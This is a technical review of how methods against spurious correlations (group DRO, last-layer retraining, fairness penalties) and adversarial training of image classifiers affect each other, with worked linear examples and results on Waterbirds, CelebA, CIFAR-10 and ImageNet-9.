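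The algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group. At each step it draws an image, computes the loss and multiplies the weight of the image's group by $\exp(\eta_q L)$, where $L$ is the loss and $\eta_q$ is a small constant. It then rescales the weights to sum to one and updates the network with a step proportional to that group's weight. For example, with four groups at 0.25 and $\eta_q = 0.1$, an image with a loss of 2 raises its group's weight to about 0.29. A group with persistently high losses gains weight until the network improves on it.

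Group DRO alone was not enough, because large networks can fit every training image, and once the loss is close to zero in all groups there is no worst group left to emphasise. With the usual settings, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 60.0% after standard training and 76.9% after group DRO. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces in which hair colour correlates with gender, both methods reached only 41.1%. To stop the networks from fitting every image, Sagawa and colleagues raised the penalty on large network weights from 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and to 0.1 for CelebA. Worst-group accuracy with group DRO rose to 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA, compared with 21.3% and 37.8% for standard training with the same penalties. Further tuning raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 91.4%, with an average accuracy of 93.5%, compared with an average of 97.0% for standard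 training.

Group DRO and adversarial training both minimise a worst-case loss, but group DRO takes the worst case over mixtures of the training groups, while adversarial training takes it over perturbations of each image. The mixtures contain only unaltered images, so group DRO doesn't directly constrain how the network responds to an attacked one. Any effect on adversarial robustness must come indirectly, from the features the network uses, the position of its decision boundary or the strong regularisation penalty.

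The penalty would complicate an attack experiment because it changes the size of the network's weights, and so perhaps its sensitivity to small changes in the image. Comparing a group DRO network with an ordinary network at the default penalty would measure the combined effect of group DRO and the different penalty. The better control is a network with standard training and the same penalty, even though its worst-group accuracy is very poor.

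### Retraining only the last layer

Another method needs less compute because it retrains only the classifier's last layer. This layer computes each label's score as a weighted sum of features, which are numbers it receives from the rest of the network (the feature extractor). Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that standard training often produces good core features but gives too much weight to the spurious ones.

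Their main evidence comes from Waterbirds. A ResNet-50 trained on the usual images, where the background matches the bird 95% of the time, had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 93.7%. A network trained without any birds on the wrong background reached 94% on grey, although its worst-group accuracy on ordinary backgrounds was only 38.4%. Both came close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds. The networks could recognise the birds, but the backgrounds overrode this information.

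Their remedy, deep feature reweighting, begins with standard training. The researcher then runs a small set of held-out images, with equal numbers from each group, through the fixed extractor and fits a new last layer to the resulting features by logistic regression. Since the background doesn't predict the label in this set, the new layer gives it less weight. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) report a worst-group accuracy of 92.4% on Waterbirds with their version of the method, compared with 81.9% for standard training with balanced classes and 90.7% for group DRO.

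It is tempting to conclude that adversarial vulnerability stays the same because the extractor does. That doesn't follow. With two labels, the decision depends on the sign of $v \cdot z(x) + b$, where $z(x)$ is the list of features, $v$ is the difference between the two labels' weights in the last layer, and $b$ is a constant. A small change $\delta$ in the pixels changes the features by about $J\delta$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. The smallest change that flips the label therefore has a size of approximately

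$$\frac{|v \cdot z(x) + b|}{\|J^{\top} v\|_{q}}$$

with $q = 1$ for L-infinity attacks and $q = 2$ for L2 attacks. Retraining leaves $z$ and $J$ fixed but changes $v$ and $b$, so it changes both the numerator and the denominator. The distance to the decision boundary can grow or shrink.

The fixed extractor does set some limits. If an attacker can give a waterbird exactly the same features as a landbird within the budget, any last layer will assign both the same label, and retraining can't help. If no attack within the budget moves the features far, a last layer with moderate weights will be hard to fool. For this reason, when Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) tested adversarially trained networks on Waterbirds in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, they trained only a new last layer, so that the networks would stay robust to attack.

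Between these extremes, the result depends on which feature the attacker can change more easily. In an invented example, a network has one feature for the bird and one for the background, and a negative score means "landbird". For a waterbird on water, both features equal 1 and each has a weight of 0.5, so the score is 1. Retraining moves all the weight to the bird feature, and the score stays at 1. The attack can lower both features at once.

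| Largest reduction within the budget | Attacked score, original layer | Attacked score, retrained layer |
|---|---|---|
| Bird 1.2, background 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Bird 0.4, background 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

In the first row, retraining makes the network vulnerable because it now depends entirely on the feature that is easier to attack. In the second, retraining makes the network safer. For a waterbird on land, where the background feature is −1, the original network's score is zero before any attack. Retraining raises the score to 1, which is high enough to withstand the second attack but not the first. Experiments should report robust accuracy for each group, because a single figure for the whole test set would hide these differences.

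Such an experiment could use the attacks in *On Certifying and Improving Generalization to Unseen Domains* (2022), which include a PGD attack that changes the features directly, within an L2 limit, as well as the usual attack on pixels. Because last-layer retraining keeps the extractor, running the same feature attack before and after retraining would isolate the new layer's contribution. The pixel attack would test the whole network. The experimenter would also need to check the size of the output scores, since logistic regression can rescale them, and Croce and Hein showed that extreme scores can make PGD fail without making a network more robust.

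### Invariant training and new domains

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) requires training images from several environments, such as different hospitals or cameras. It looks for features on which the same predictor works best in every environment, according to *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023). IRM should therefore discard a background that appears with waterbirds in one environment but not in another.

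In practice, invariant risk minimization (IRM) may not stop a network from using spurious features. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) cites a proof that IRMv1, the practical version of IRM, risks using features of the environment when there are too few training environments, and a simple example in which IRMv1 fails badly. An attack on a network trained with IRM would therefore be hard to interpret unless the experimenter first showed that the network had stopped using the spurious features.

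Domain generalisation means training a classifier on several domains so that it works on another it has never seen. *On Certifying and Improving Generalization to Unseen Domains* used PGD to show that classifiers trained this way can still lose accuracy under changes other than common corruptions. *Adversarial Robustness for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2021) mainly concerns a related task, in which the network also trains on unlabelled images from the new domain. The study's proposed defence, RFA, raised the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 0.15% to 36.46%, and that of a larger network from 5.47% to 50.47%. RFA also significantly improved the robustness of DecAug, a domain generalisation method, on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

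So adaptation to a new domain gave little protection against attack, and a separate defence provided most of the protection. It is impossible to tell from these figures whether the adaptation did any harm, because a robust accuracy of 0.15% could hardly fall further. A more recent study of spurious correlations and attacks, *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026), instead examines how training on perturbed images affects robustness to distribution shift.

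### Equal accuracy across groups

The closest direct test comes from research on fairness. Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, trained classifiers to have similar losses for different groups of people and then attacked them. To the average loss $L(\theta)$ they added a penalty for differences between the groups:

$$\min_\theta \; L(\theta) + \lambda \sum_{a} \left| L_a(\theta) - L(\theta) \right|$$

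$L_a$ is the loss for group $a$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Like group DRO, this method trades some average performance for better results in the worst-performing group.

They attribute this to the penalty moving the decision boundary closer to the data, and prove it for a simple case with two equally common classes, each of which is also a group. Every image is a single number. One class is spread around −1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the other around 1 with a larger standard deviation $K$. The classifier assigns everything above a threshold to the second class. Because the second class is more spread out, it has more errors at the threshold with the best average accuracy. Equalising the errors moves the threshold towards the first class, where the data are dense, so more examples end up close to the boundary. Within certain limits on $K$ and the attack budget,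 Tran and colleagues show that the equal-error threshold is closer to the data, on average, than any other threshold between the two means.

The following figures apply their formulas to $K = 2$ and an attacker who can move each number by 0.25.

| | Best average accuracy | Equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.24 | −0.33 |
| Average accuracy | 77.0% | 74.8% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 64.8% | 74.8% |
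| Average accuracy under attack | 72.0% | 68.4% |
| Worst-group accuracy under attack | 60.1% | 66.2% |

Equalising the groups lowers average accuracy under attack by 3.6 points. Part of this drop comes from lower ordinary accuracy, but the attack also does more damage: it lowers accuracy by 6.4 points instead of about 5. Worst-group accuracy under attack still rises by about six points. In this example, worst-group accuracy trades off against average accuracy under attack, but not against worst-group accuracy under attack.

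*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) repeats the finding about the boundary and adds that a fairness intervention can make the groups it is meant to help more susceptible to attack. Here, however, the more spread-out class becomes less susceptible. Its accuracy under attack rises from 60.1% to 70.6%, while the other class's accuracy falls from 83.8% to 66.2%.

Tran and colleagues report a similar conflict in neural networks on several vision tasks. In one example, they trained an ordinary network and one with a fairness penalty to estimate age from face photographs in UTKFace, then attacked both with a one-step L-infinity gradient attack. The attack changed the predictions of the network with the penalty but not those of the ordinary network. Because the attack took only one step, a stronger one might fool both.

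The theory applies only loosely to Waterbirds. With a single threshold, the only way to help one group is to move the boundary towards the other. A network can also help the minority groups by relying on the bird instead of the background, which need not bring the boundary closer to the data. But if the core feature is weak or hard to learn, group DRO might still have to move the boundary towards one group to help another.

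### A colour cue in CIFAR-10

Moayeri and colleagues added a spurious feature to CIFAR-10 to see whether it would protect a network from attack. They tinted each image red or green by adding 0.25 to every value in one colour channel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Red was the expected tint for five of the classes and green for the other five. In the strongest version, 19 images had the expected tint for every one with the opposite tint. In the weakest, the numbers were equal, so colour was useless for predicting the label.

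They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on each version, with standard training, and attacked it on test images with the same correlation between colour and class. The stronger the correlation, the higher the accuracy under attack. Ordinary accuracy also rose, as expected when the images contain an extra clue, but by less. The difference in accuracy between the strongest and weakest correlation was up to four times as large under attack as without it. Making images lighter or darker instead of tinting them gave similar results. The paper's text does not specify the norm or budget of the attack, so the size of the effect is hard to compare with other results.

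A likely reason for the effect is the size of the tint. A change of 0.25 is about eight times the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255. Applied to all 1,024 values of one channel, it has an L2 norm of 8, which is 16 times the usual budget of 0.5. An attacker with either budget can't remove the tint, so it remains a good clue to which five classes the image could belong to. The attacker may still be able to get a cat classified as a deer, which has the same tint, but has more trouble getting it classified as something from the other half of the classes.

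This suggests, but doesn't show, that a network loses some protection when it stops using such a cue. Moayeri and colleagues compared networks trained on data with and without a useful tint; they didn't remove the cue from a network that had learned it. Group DRO and last-layer retraining start from data in which the cue is present, and they may change the other features or their weights in ways this comparison can't measure.

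The test images changed along with the training images. The network with the strongest cue was attacked on images where the tint matched the label 95% of the time, and methods against spurious correlations are not designed for that situation. Suppose that under attack this network correctly labels 60% of the images with the expected tint and 10% of the others, while a network that ignores tint correctly labels 45% of each kind (invented figures). Ignoring the tint then lowers robust accuracy from 57.5% to 45% on test images with the original correlation, but raises it from 35% to 45% on a test set with equal numbers of both kinds.

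Finally, the result may not extend to subtler cues. If a spurious feature is a faint pattern that an attacker can erase or imitate within the budget, removing it could improve robust accuracy. Moayeri and colleagues call their example contrived. They claim only that some spurious correlations protect against attack, while others may cause vulnerability.

They also tested a more natural cue, image backgrounds, using ImageNet-9, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. They fine-tuned networks, most of them adversarially trained, on images with backgrounds from either the same class or a random one, and tested each network on the same kind of images. The attack used the norm and budget from the network's adversarial training. Same-class backgrounds raised accuracy for every network, and nearly always raised it more under attack than without one. Backgrounds can therefore protect in the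 same way as the tint, at least in networks trained to withstand attacks. But the training and test images again changed together. A direct test would take one network that relies on backgrounds, retrain it to ignore them, and attack both versions on the same images, with separate results for each group.

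## Why adversarial training can increase reliance on spurious features

In theory, adversarial training could make a model less robust to distribution shift. Moayeri and colleagues argue that it can increase a model's reliance on spurious features, because an attacker who can make only limited changes to an image does less damage to a model that uses many features than to one that uses a few. Whether this argument holds depends on the norm used to limit those changes, as an example with two features shows.

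### A classifier with two features

Suppose each image consists of only two numbers. The first is a core feature, the shape of the bird, and the second is a spurious feature, the background. A waterbird on water is the point $(1, 1)$, and a landbird on land is $(-1, -1)$. A linear classifier computes the score $w \cdot x = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ and answers "waterbird" if the score is positive. The smallest change that brings the score to zero has the size

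$$d(x) = \frac{|w \cdot x|}{\|w\|_q}$$

where $\|w\|_q$ is the dual norm of the weights, which is the L2 norm for L2 attacks, the L1 norm for L-infinity attacks and the L-infinity norm for L1 attacks.

The table compares a classifier that uses only the core feature with one that spreads its weight over both, for a waterbird on water.

| Weights | Score | L1 distance | L2 distance | L-infinity distance |
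|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |

To fool the classifier with spread weights, an attacker has to lower the two features by a total of 2. That change has an L1 norm of 2, twice that of lowering the core feature alone by 1. Lowering each feature by 1 has an L2 norm of 1.41. The L-infinity norm counts only the largest single change, so lowering both features by 1 has the same norm as lowering one, and spreading the weights doesn't make the classifier more robust.

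The classifier with the extra distance does worse when the features disagree. For a waterbird on land, $(1, -1)$, the spread weights give a score of 0, so the image lies on the boundary. The core-only classifier still gives it a score of 1.

Despite this drawback, adversarial training favors the spread classifier over the core-only classifier if the attacker's budget is large enough. Suppose the background matches the bird in 95% of the training images, and the attacker has an L2 budget of 1.2. The core-only classifier then fails on every image under attack, because every image is at a distance of only 1 from its decision boundary. The spread classifier withstands the attack on the matching 95%, and no other weights do better. At a budget of 0.8, the core-only classifier withstands every attack, so using the background has no benefit.

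The result for L-infinity changes when the spurious feature has a larger scale. If the background feature takes the values 3 and −3 instead of 1 and −1, a waterbird on water is $(1, 3)$. Its L-infinity distance from the boundary is 1 with weights (1, 0), 2 with weights (1, 1), and 3 with weights (0, 1). At a budget of 2, the background-only classifier withstands the attack on 95% of the training images, and the core-only classifier on none. L-infinity training therefore favours the spurious feature and gives the bird no weight. Even without an attack, the background-only classifier has a worst-group accuracy of zero, compared with 100% for the core-only classifier. The tint that Moayeri and colleagues added to CIFAR-10 was a spurious feature of this kind.

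In real images a feature covers many pixels, which affects L2 and L-infinity distances differently. In an idealised case, a bird covers 10,000 pixel values and the background covers 40,000, each with a pattern of the same strength $a$ at every value. The L2 distance to the decision boundary is $100a$ for a classifier that uses the bird, $200a$ for one that uses the background and about $224a$ for one that uses both. The L-infinity distance is $a$ in all three cases. L2 training should therefore favour backgrounds more than L-infinity training does, because backgrounds are large.

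### The adversarial loss in closed form

Moayeri and colleagues work out the general argument for linear regression, in which the model predicts a number instead of a label. The outcome is

$$Y = \langle X, \theta^{\mathrm{opt}} \rangle + W$$

where $X$ is a list of $m$ features with a joint Gaussian distribution, mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, and $W$ is independent Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma_w^2$. The true weights $\theta^{\mathrm{opt}}$ are zero for every spurious feature. The spurious features correlate with the core ones, but they tell a model nothing about $Y$ that the core features don't already tell it. With standard training on unlimited data, the model therefore learns $\theta^{\mathrm{opt}}$ and ignores them.

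The adversarial loss is the average squared error after an attacker has made the error of each example as large as possible:

$$L_{p,\varepsilon}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \left(Y - \langle X + \delta, \theta \rangle\right)^2\right]$$

The first step is to solve the inner maximisation. A change $\delta$ moves the prediction by $\langle \delta, \theta \rangle$, and Hölder's inequality limits this movement to $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q$. The attacker can always reach the limit, and can choose the sign that makes the existing error worse. An L-infinity attacker changes every feature by $\varepsilon$, an L2 attacker changes each feature in proportion to its weight, and an L1 attacker spends everything on the feature with the largest weight. In each case the worst squared error is

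$$\left(|Y - \langle X, \theta \rangle| + \varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\right)^2$$

The second step is to average this over the data. The error without an attack, $Y - \langle X, \theta \rangle$, is Gaussian with variance

$$\sigma_\theta^2 = (\theta - \theta^{\mathrm{opt}})^{\top} \Sigma\, (\theta - \theta^{\mathrm{opt}}) + \sigma_w^2$$

and the average absolute value of a Gaussian number with mean zero is $c_1 = \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ times its standard deviation. Expanding the square and averaging gives Theorem 1 of Moayeri and colleagues:

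$$L_{p,\varepsilon}(\theta) = c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \left(c_1 \sigma_\theta + \varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\right)^2, \qquad c_2 = 1 - c_1^2$$

The loss is convex, so an optimiser can reliably find its minimum. The loss now depends only on the ordinary error $\sigma_\theta$ and the dual norm of the weights.

For any positive budget, a model with smaller core weights has a lower adversarial loss than $\theta^{\mathrm{opt}}$. The ordinary error is minimal at $\theta^{\mathrm{opt}}$, so a small change in the weights raises it only in proportion to the square of the change, while the dual norm can fall in direct proportion. Smaller core weights leave part of the outcome unpredicted, and a spurious feature that correlates with the core features can predict some of that part. Whether using the spurious feature lowers the adversarial loss depends on how much it adds to the dual norm.

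The figures below apply the formula to one core and one spurious feature, each with a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation is 0.8, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the true weights are (1, 0), and the budget is 0.5.

| Weights (core, spurious) | Loss without attack | Under L1 attack | Under L2 attack | Under L-infinity attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.010 | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.340 |
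| (0.8, 0) | 0.050 | 0.353 | 0.353 | 0.353 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.026 | 0.289 | 0.302 | 0.405 |

Reducing the core weight to 0.8 does not lower the adversarial loss by itself. Under L1 and L2 attacks, it does lower the loss if the spurious feature also contributes to the prediction, because a spurious weight of 0.2 does not change the largest weight and adds very little to the Euclidean length of the weights. Under L-infinity attacks, the same spurious weight adds its full 0.2 to the sum of the absolute weights, and the loss rises. The loss under L-infinity attacks is lowest here when the core weight shrinks slightly, to about 0.93, and the spurious weight stays at zero.

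For L2 attacks the best weights satisfy $(\Sigma + \lambda I)\,\theta = \Sigma\,\theta^{\mathrm{opt}}$, where $\lambda$ is a positive number that grows with the budget. With two features of standard deviation 1 and correlation $r$, and true weights (1, 0), the spurious weight is

$$\theta_2 = \frac{r\lambda}{(1+\lambda)^2 - r^2}$$

It is zero only if the features are uncorrelated or the attacker has no budget. In this model, L2 adversarial training with any budget that leaves the weights above zero therefore makes the model use a correlated spurious feature. But the model may rely on it only slightly, as the next table shows for the same example ($r = 0.8$). The last two columns give the squared error without an attack, before and after the correlation disappears.

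| L2 budget | Core weight | Spurious weight | Spurious share of squared weights | Error, correlation 0.8 | Error, correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 3% | 0.025 | 0.073 |
| 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 24% | 0.162 | 0.381 |
| 1.3 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 34% | 0.461 | 0.653 |

At a budget of 1.0, a model that used only the core feature and was trained against the same attack would have an error of about 0.295 whether or not the correlation held. Using the spurious feature roughly halves that error on familiar data but raises it by almost a third after the shift.

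As the attack budget grows, the spurious feature's share of the weights keeps rising, but its weight peaks and then falls, because under a strong attack every weight adds more to the loss. Above a budget of about 1.6, the best model sets all its weights to zero and predicts the average outcome for every input. Much of the error in the bottom row comes from this shrinkage of all the weights, not from the spurious feature, so a high spurious share alone is a poor measure of how much harm a shift will do.

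### Simulations with five features

Theorem 1 gives the loss but doesn't state when the spurious weights are positive. To find out, Moayeri and colleagues minimised it numerically for a model with two core and three spurious features. They built each feature from independent Gaussian numbers, with a parameter $\eta$ that sets how much the spurious features have in common with the core ones, and gave the outcome noise a standard deviation of 0.1. Their measure of reliance was the share of the squared weights on spurious features, the same share as in the table above:

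$$\mathrm{NFS}(\theta) = \frac{\sum_{i \in S} \theta_i^2}{\sum_j \theta_j^2}$$

where $S$ is the set of spurious features.

Under L1 and L2 training, the model's relative reliance on spurious features rose with the attack budget. Moayeri and colleagues explain this as a game between the model and the attacker. If the model uses only core features, the attacker uses the whole budget to alter them, which makes the unaltered spurious features more useful to the model. If the model used only spurious features, the reverse would hold. The equilibrium is therefore a model that uses both, with more weight on the spurious features as the budget grows. This explanation doesn't apply to L-infinity attacks, because the attacker can alter the spurious features without altering the core ones any less. When the two kinds of features had equal scales, L-infinity training put no weight on the spurious ones.

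Under L1 attacks, the share of weight on spurious features levelled off at the proportion of features that are spurious, for example 60% when three of five are. The dual norm for these attacks is the size of the largest weight, so once one weight is large, raising the others to the same level adds no penalty. With a strong attacker, the model ends up weighting all features equally. A model with many spurious features and few core ones could therefore rely mostly on the spurious ones, even if each is only weakly correlated with the outcome. Adding spurious features also raised their share under L2 attacks.

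When Moayeri et al. multiplied the spurious features by a constant, models trained against L-infinity attacks began to rely on them, and relied on them more as the constant and the perturbation budget grew. Moayeri et al. summarise this as requiring the spurious features to have a larger scale than the core ones, but the formula implies a stricter condition. With one core feature and one spurious feature of correlation $r$, the spurious weight stays at zero until the spurious feature's scale exceeds $1/r$ times the core feature's. That is 1.25 times for a correlation of 0.8, and much more for a weakly correlated feature. In the five-feature model with $\eta = 0.25$ and equal true weights on the two core features, the threshold is about 2.8.

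Finally, they simulated a distribution shift by adding random noise to the numbers that relate the spurious features to the core ones. They compared two adversarially trained models, one restricted to core features and one free to use all features. They set $\eta = 0.25$ and, for L-infinity, used spurious features at three times the scale. Which model had the lower loss before the shift depended on the settings, but the shift increased the unrestricted model's loss more in every comparison.

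### What the linear model leaves out

Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge two limits of the theory. Their model has separate inputs for core and spurious features, but in a photograph these features can overlap, for example when an object's colour is the spurious feature. They still consider the separate case useful because backgrounds and stray objects occupy their own part of the image. The theorem also concerns the average loss over unlimited data, not the weights a model would learn from a finite training set.

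Work on finite data supports the role of the norm. In *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022) use the same expression for the worst squared error, but average it over a training set instead of a Gaussian population. They compared adversarial training with two standard ways of shrinking weights, using ten measurements from each of 442 diabetes patients. L-infinity training behaved like the lasso, which penalises the L1 norm and sets many weights to exactly zero. L2 training behaved like ridge regression, which penalises the squared L2 norm and tends to share weight among correlated inputs. With L2 training, all the weights collapsed to zero together at a budget of about 0.3, a collapse that the population formula also predicts. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) also reports solutions similar to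 those of weight-shrinking methods in some scenarios.

Ribeiro and colleagues prove a stronger result for models with more weights than training examples, which can fit the training data perfectly in many ways. For every attack budget below a threshold, L2 adversarial training produces the perfect fit whose weights have the smallest L2 norm, and L-infinity training produces one whose weights have the smallest L1 norm. Below the threshold, which fit training produces therefore depends on the attack's norm but not on its budget.

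The comparison with ridge regression also means that anything that penalises large weights, not just adversarial training, can push a linear model towards correlated spurious features. Consistent with this, Sagawa and colleagues saw worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fall sharply when they combined standard training with a much larger weight penalty. But the penalty also stopped the network from memorising the few birds on the wrong background, which is probably the simpler explanation.

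The argument further assumes that the attacker chooses a separate change for every image. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* proposes domain-wise adversarial training, in which all the images from one training domain share a single perturbation. In the linear model, a shared perturbation replaces the average size of the errors in the loss with the size of their average:

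$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{E}\left[(e - \langle \delta, \theta \rangle)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}[e^2] + 2\varepsilon\,|\mathbb{E}[e]|\,\|\theta\|_q + \varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_q^2$$

where $e$ is the error without an attack. If the errors in a domain average out to zero, the middle term vanishes and the pressure to spread the weights is weaker. A model that leans on a domain's typical background, and so errs in the same direction throughout the domain, still pays for it. On handwritten digits with a misleading colour, accuracy in new domains was 58.5% after standard training, 57.9% after ordinary adversarial training and 68.4% with shared perturbations. On NICO, a set of photographs of objects in varied contexts, the figures were 72.1%, 70.5% and 72.6%, with uncertainties of up to 1.7 points, so only the result on digits is clear.

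A more basic limit is that standard training in the regression model ignores spurious features completely, so adversarial training can only leave reliance on them unchanged or increase it. Real networks use backgrounds even after standard training, so their reliance could also decrease. Moayeri and colleagues concede that their theory can't explain why L-infinity training seemed to reduce background reliance in a few of the networks they tested on real images.

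### When L-infinity perturbations reduce reliance

*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, January 2026) starts from a classifier that already uses the spurious feature. The labels are 1 and −1, and both features are noisy. The core feature is Gaussian, centred on $\mu_1$ for one label and $-\mu_1$ for the other. The spurious feature is centred on $\mu_2$ or $-\mu_2$ and matches the label with probability $\zeta$. Setting $\zeta = 0.95$ corresponds to Waterbirds, where 95% of backgrounds match the label. Because the core feature is noisy, even the most accurate linear classifier for the training data gives the spurious feature some weight.

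They describe how easy each feature is to learn by its separability:

$$m_n = \mu_n^{\top} \Sigma_n^{-1} \mu_n$$

where $\Sigma_n$ is the covariance of the noise in feature $n$. For a single number this is the squared mean divided by the variance, so a feature is more separable if its two clusters are far apart or the noise is small.

Adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attack changes whenever the weights do. Wang, Pan and Wang replace it with a two-stage proxy:

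1. They fit a classifier to the unmodified training data.
2. They perturb every training example once, in the direction that most reduces this classifier's margin.
3. They fit a new classifier to the perturbed examples and test it on unperturbed data in which the spurious feature agrees with the label half the time.

A gain in accuracy over the original classifier means better robustness to the shift. The L2 budget is multiplied by the square root of the number of dimensions to make the norms comparable.

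Their main result, Theorem 6, is an equation for the relative weight of the two features after the perturbation. They solve it for means between 0.5 and 3, noise of variance 1 and a perturbation budget of 0.01, and find three regimes. If the spurious feature is more separable and the correlation is strong, both L2 and L-infinity perturbations can reduce robustness to distribution shift. If the correlation is moderate, L-infinity perturbations improve this robustness over a wide range of separabilities. If the correlation is strong but the core feature is more separable, L-infinity perturbations can still improve it.

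The following examples, calculated from their expression for training accuracy, fall in these regimes. Changes are in percentage points of accuracy on the balanced test data.

| Core mean | Spurious mean | Agreement $\zeta$ | Accuracy before | Change, L-infinity | Change, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.95 | 63.0% | −0.46 | −0.48 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.60 | 83.7% | +0.011 | −0.009 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.95 | 96.4% | +0.013 | −0.007 |

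Adversarial training has two competing effects on how much the classifier relies on the spurious feature. First, the perturbation moves typical examples, in which the core and spurious features agree, closer to the decision boundary, where they have more influence on the new classifier. This increases reliance on the spurious feature under either norm. The second effect depends on how the attacker divides the perturbation between the features. An L2 attacker changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so if the classifier relies mainly on the core feature, the attacker mostly perturbs that feature. An L-infinity attacker changes both features equally, so it perturbs the spurious feature out of proportion to its small weight, which shifts the new classifier back towards the core feature.

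The accuracy gains from L-infinity perturbations in the second and third rows of the table are tiny. They couldn't be large, because those classifiers hardly depend on the spurious feature: ignoring it entirely would raise accuracy by only 0.4 points in the second row and 1.3 in the third. In the first row, ignoring it would raise accuracy by 21 points, but the perturbation is harmful there.

Wang, Pan and Wang tested the theory on two-dimensional synthetic data with a linear classifier, first using the two-stage proxy and then using adversarial training that perturbs the data at every step. Both broadly matched the predicted pattern. A few settings showed gains under L2, but neighbouring settings did not, and the researchers attribute the gains to noise. They did not test images, because separability is hard to measure or control in image data. A complete theory of the step-by-step version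 remains an open problem.

The two analyses agree that L2 attacks push a linear model towards spurious features, and that L-infinity attacks do so only under further conditions. They disagree about whether L-infinity training can reduce reliance on those features, mainly because they start from different models. Moayeri and colleagues start from a regression model that does not rely on spurious features, while Wang, Pan and Wang start from a classifier that does. Moayeri and colleagues also find the best model against an attacker who responds to that model, whereas Wang, Pan and Wang's proxy trains a second classifier on perturbations aimed at the first.

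Scale and separability are also different properties. Multiplying a feature and its noise by three triples the feature's scale and the attack budget needed to reverse it, but leaves its separability unchanged. Wang, Pan and Wang varied the means while holding the noise fixed, which changes both properties, so their results can't show whether a spurious feature is dangerous because it is easy to learn or because it is large compared with the attack budget. Rescaling one feature together with its noise would distinguish between the two explanations.

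## What adversarially trained classifiers do when backgrounds and other conditions change

Networks adversarially trained against L2 attacks rely more on image backgrounds than standard networks do, while the results for L-infinity training are mixed. A linear theory by Moayeri and colleagues roughly predicts this pattern, and they tested the theory in 2022 on twenty adversarially trained ImageNet networks. But adversarial training also makes networks less accurate on ordinary images, and less accurate networks may rely more on backgrounds however they were trained. After adjusting for accuracy, the size of the remaining effect varies from test to test.

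### The twenty networks

The networks come from a public collection of ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s trained against a three-step PGD attack, at five L2 and five L-infinity budgets. Ordinary accuracy is 69.8% for the standard ResNet-18 and 75.8% for the standard ResNet-50. The table gives it for the adversarially trained versions, in per cent.

| L2 budget | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | L-infinity budget | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
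|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67.4 | 74.1 | 0.5/255 | 66.1 | 73.7 |
| 0.5 | 65.5 | 73.2 | 1/255 | 63.5 | 72.1 |
| 1 | 62.3 | 70.4 | 2/255 | 59.6 | 69.1 |
| 3 | 53.1 | 62.8 | 4/255 | 52.5 | 63.9 |
| 5 | 45.6 | 56.1 | 8/255 | 42.1 | 54.5 |

At the largest budgets, adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy by about 20 points or more. The two networks of the same size in each row have similar accuracies, so a large accuracy difference doesn't confound the comparison between norms.

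### Tests with changed backgrounds

The background gap is the difference in a network's accuracy between two ImageNet-9 test sets, one with objects pasted onto backgrounds from the same class and one with backgrounds from a random class:

$$\text{background gap} = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{same class}} - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{random class}}$$

Both sets contain pasted objects, so errors caused by the pasting itself should largely cancel out.

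Moayeri and colleagues found that nine of the ten L2 networks and five of the ten L-infinity networks had a larger gap than the standard baselines. They also expressed the gap as a percentage of accuracy on same-class backgrounds, since a weaker network has less accuracy to lose. On this measure, the ResNet-50 trained at an L2 budget of 5 lost 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50.

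Dividing by a lower accuracy inflates the relative gap, but this is very unlikely to explain the whole difference. If the gap in percentage points had stayed the same, accuracy on same-class backgrounds would have had to fall by about half to produce these figures. Ordinary ImageNet accuracy fell by only a quarter, and accuracy on same-class backgrounds probably fell by less, because distinguishing nine broad classes is much easier than distinguishing 1,000.

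Lower accuracy could still cause the background gap. *Corner Cases* (2025) cites an earlier conclusion that more accurate models rely less on backgrounds. If so, anything that lowers a network's accuracy, including adversarial training, might increase its background gap.

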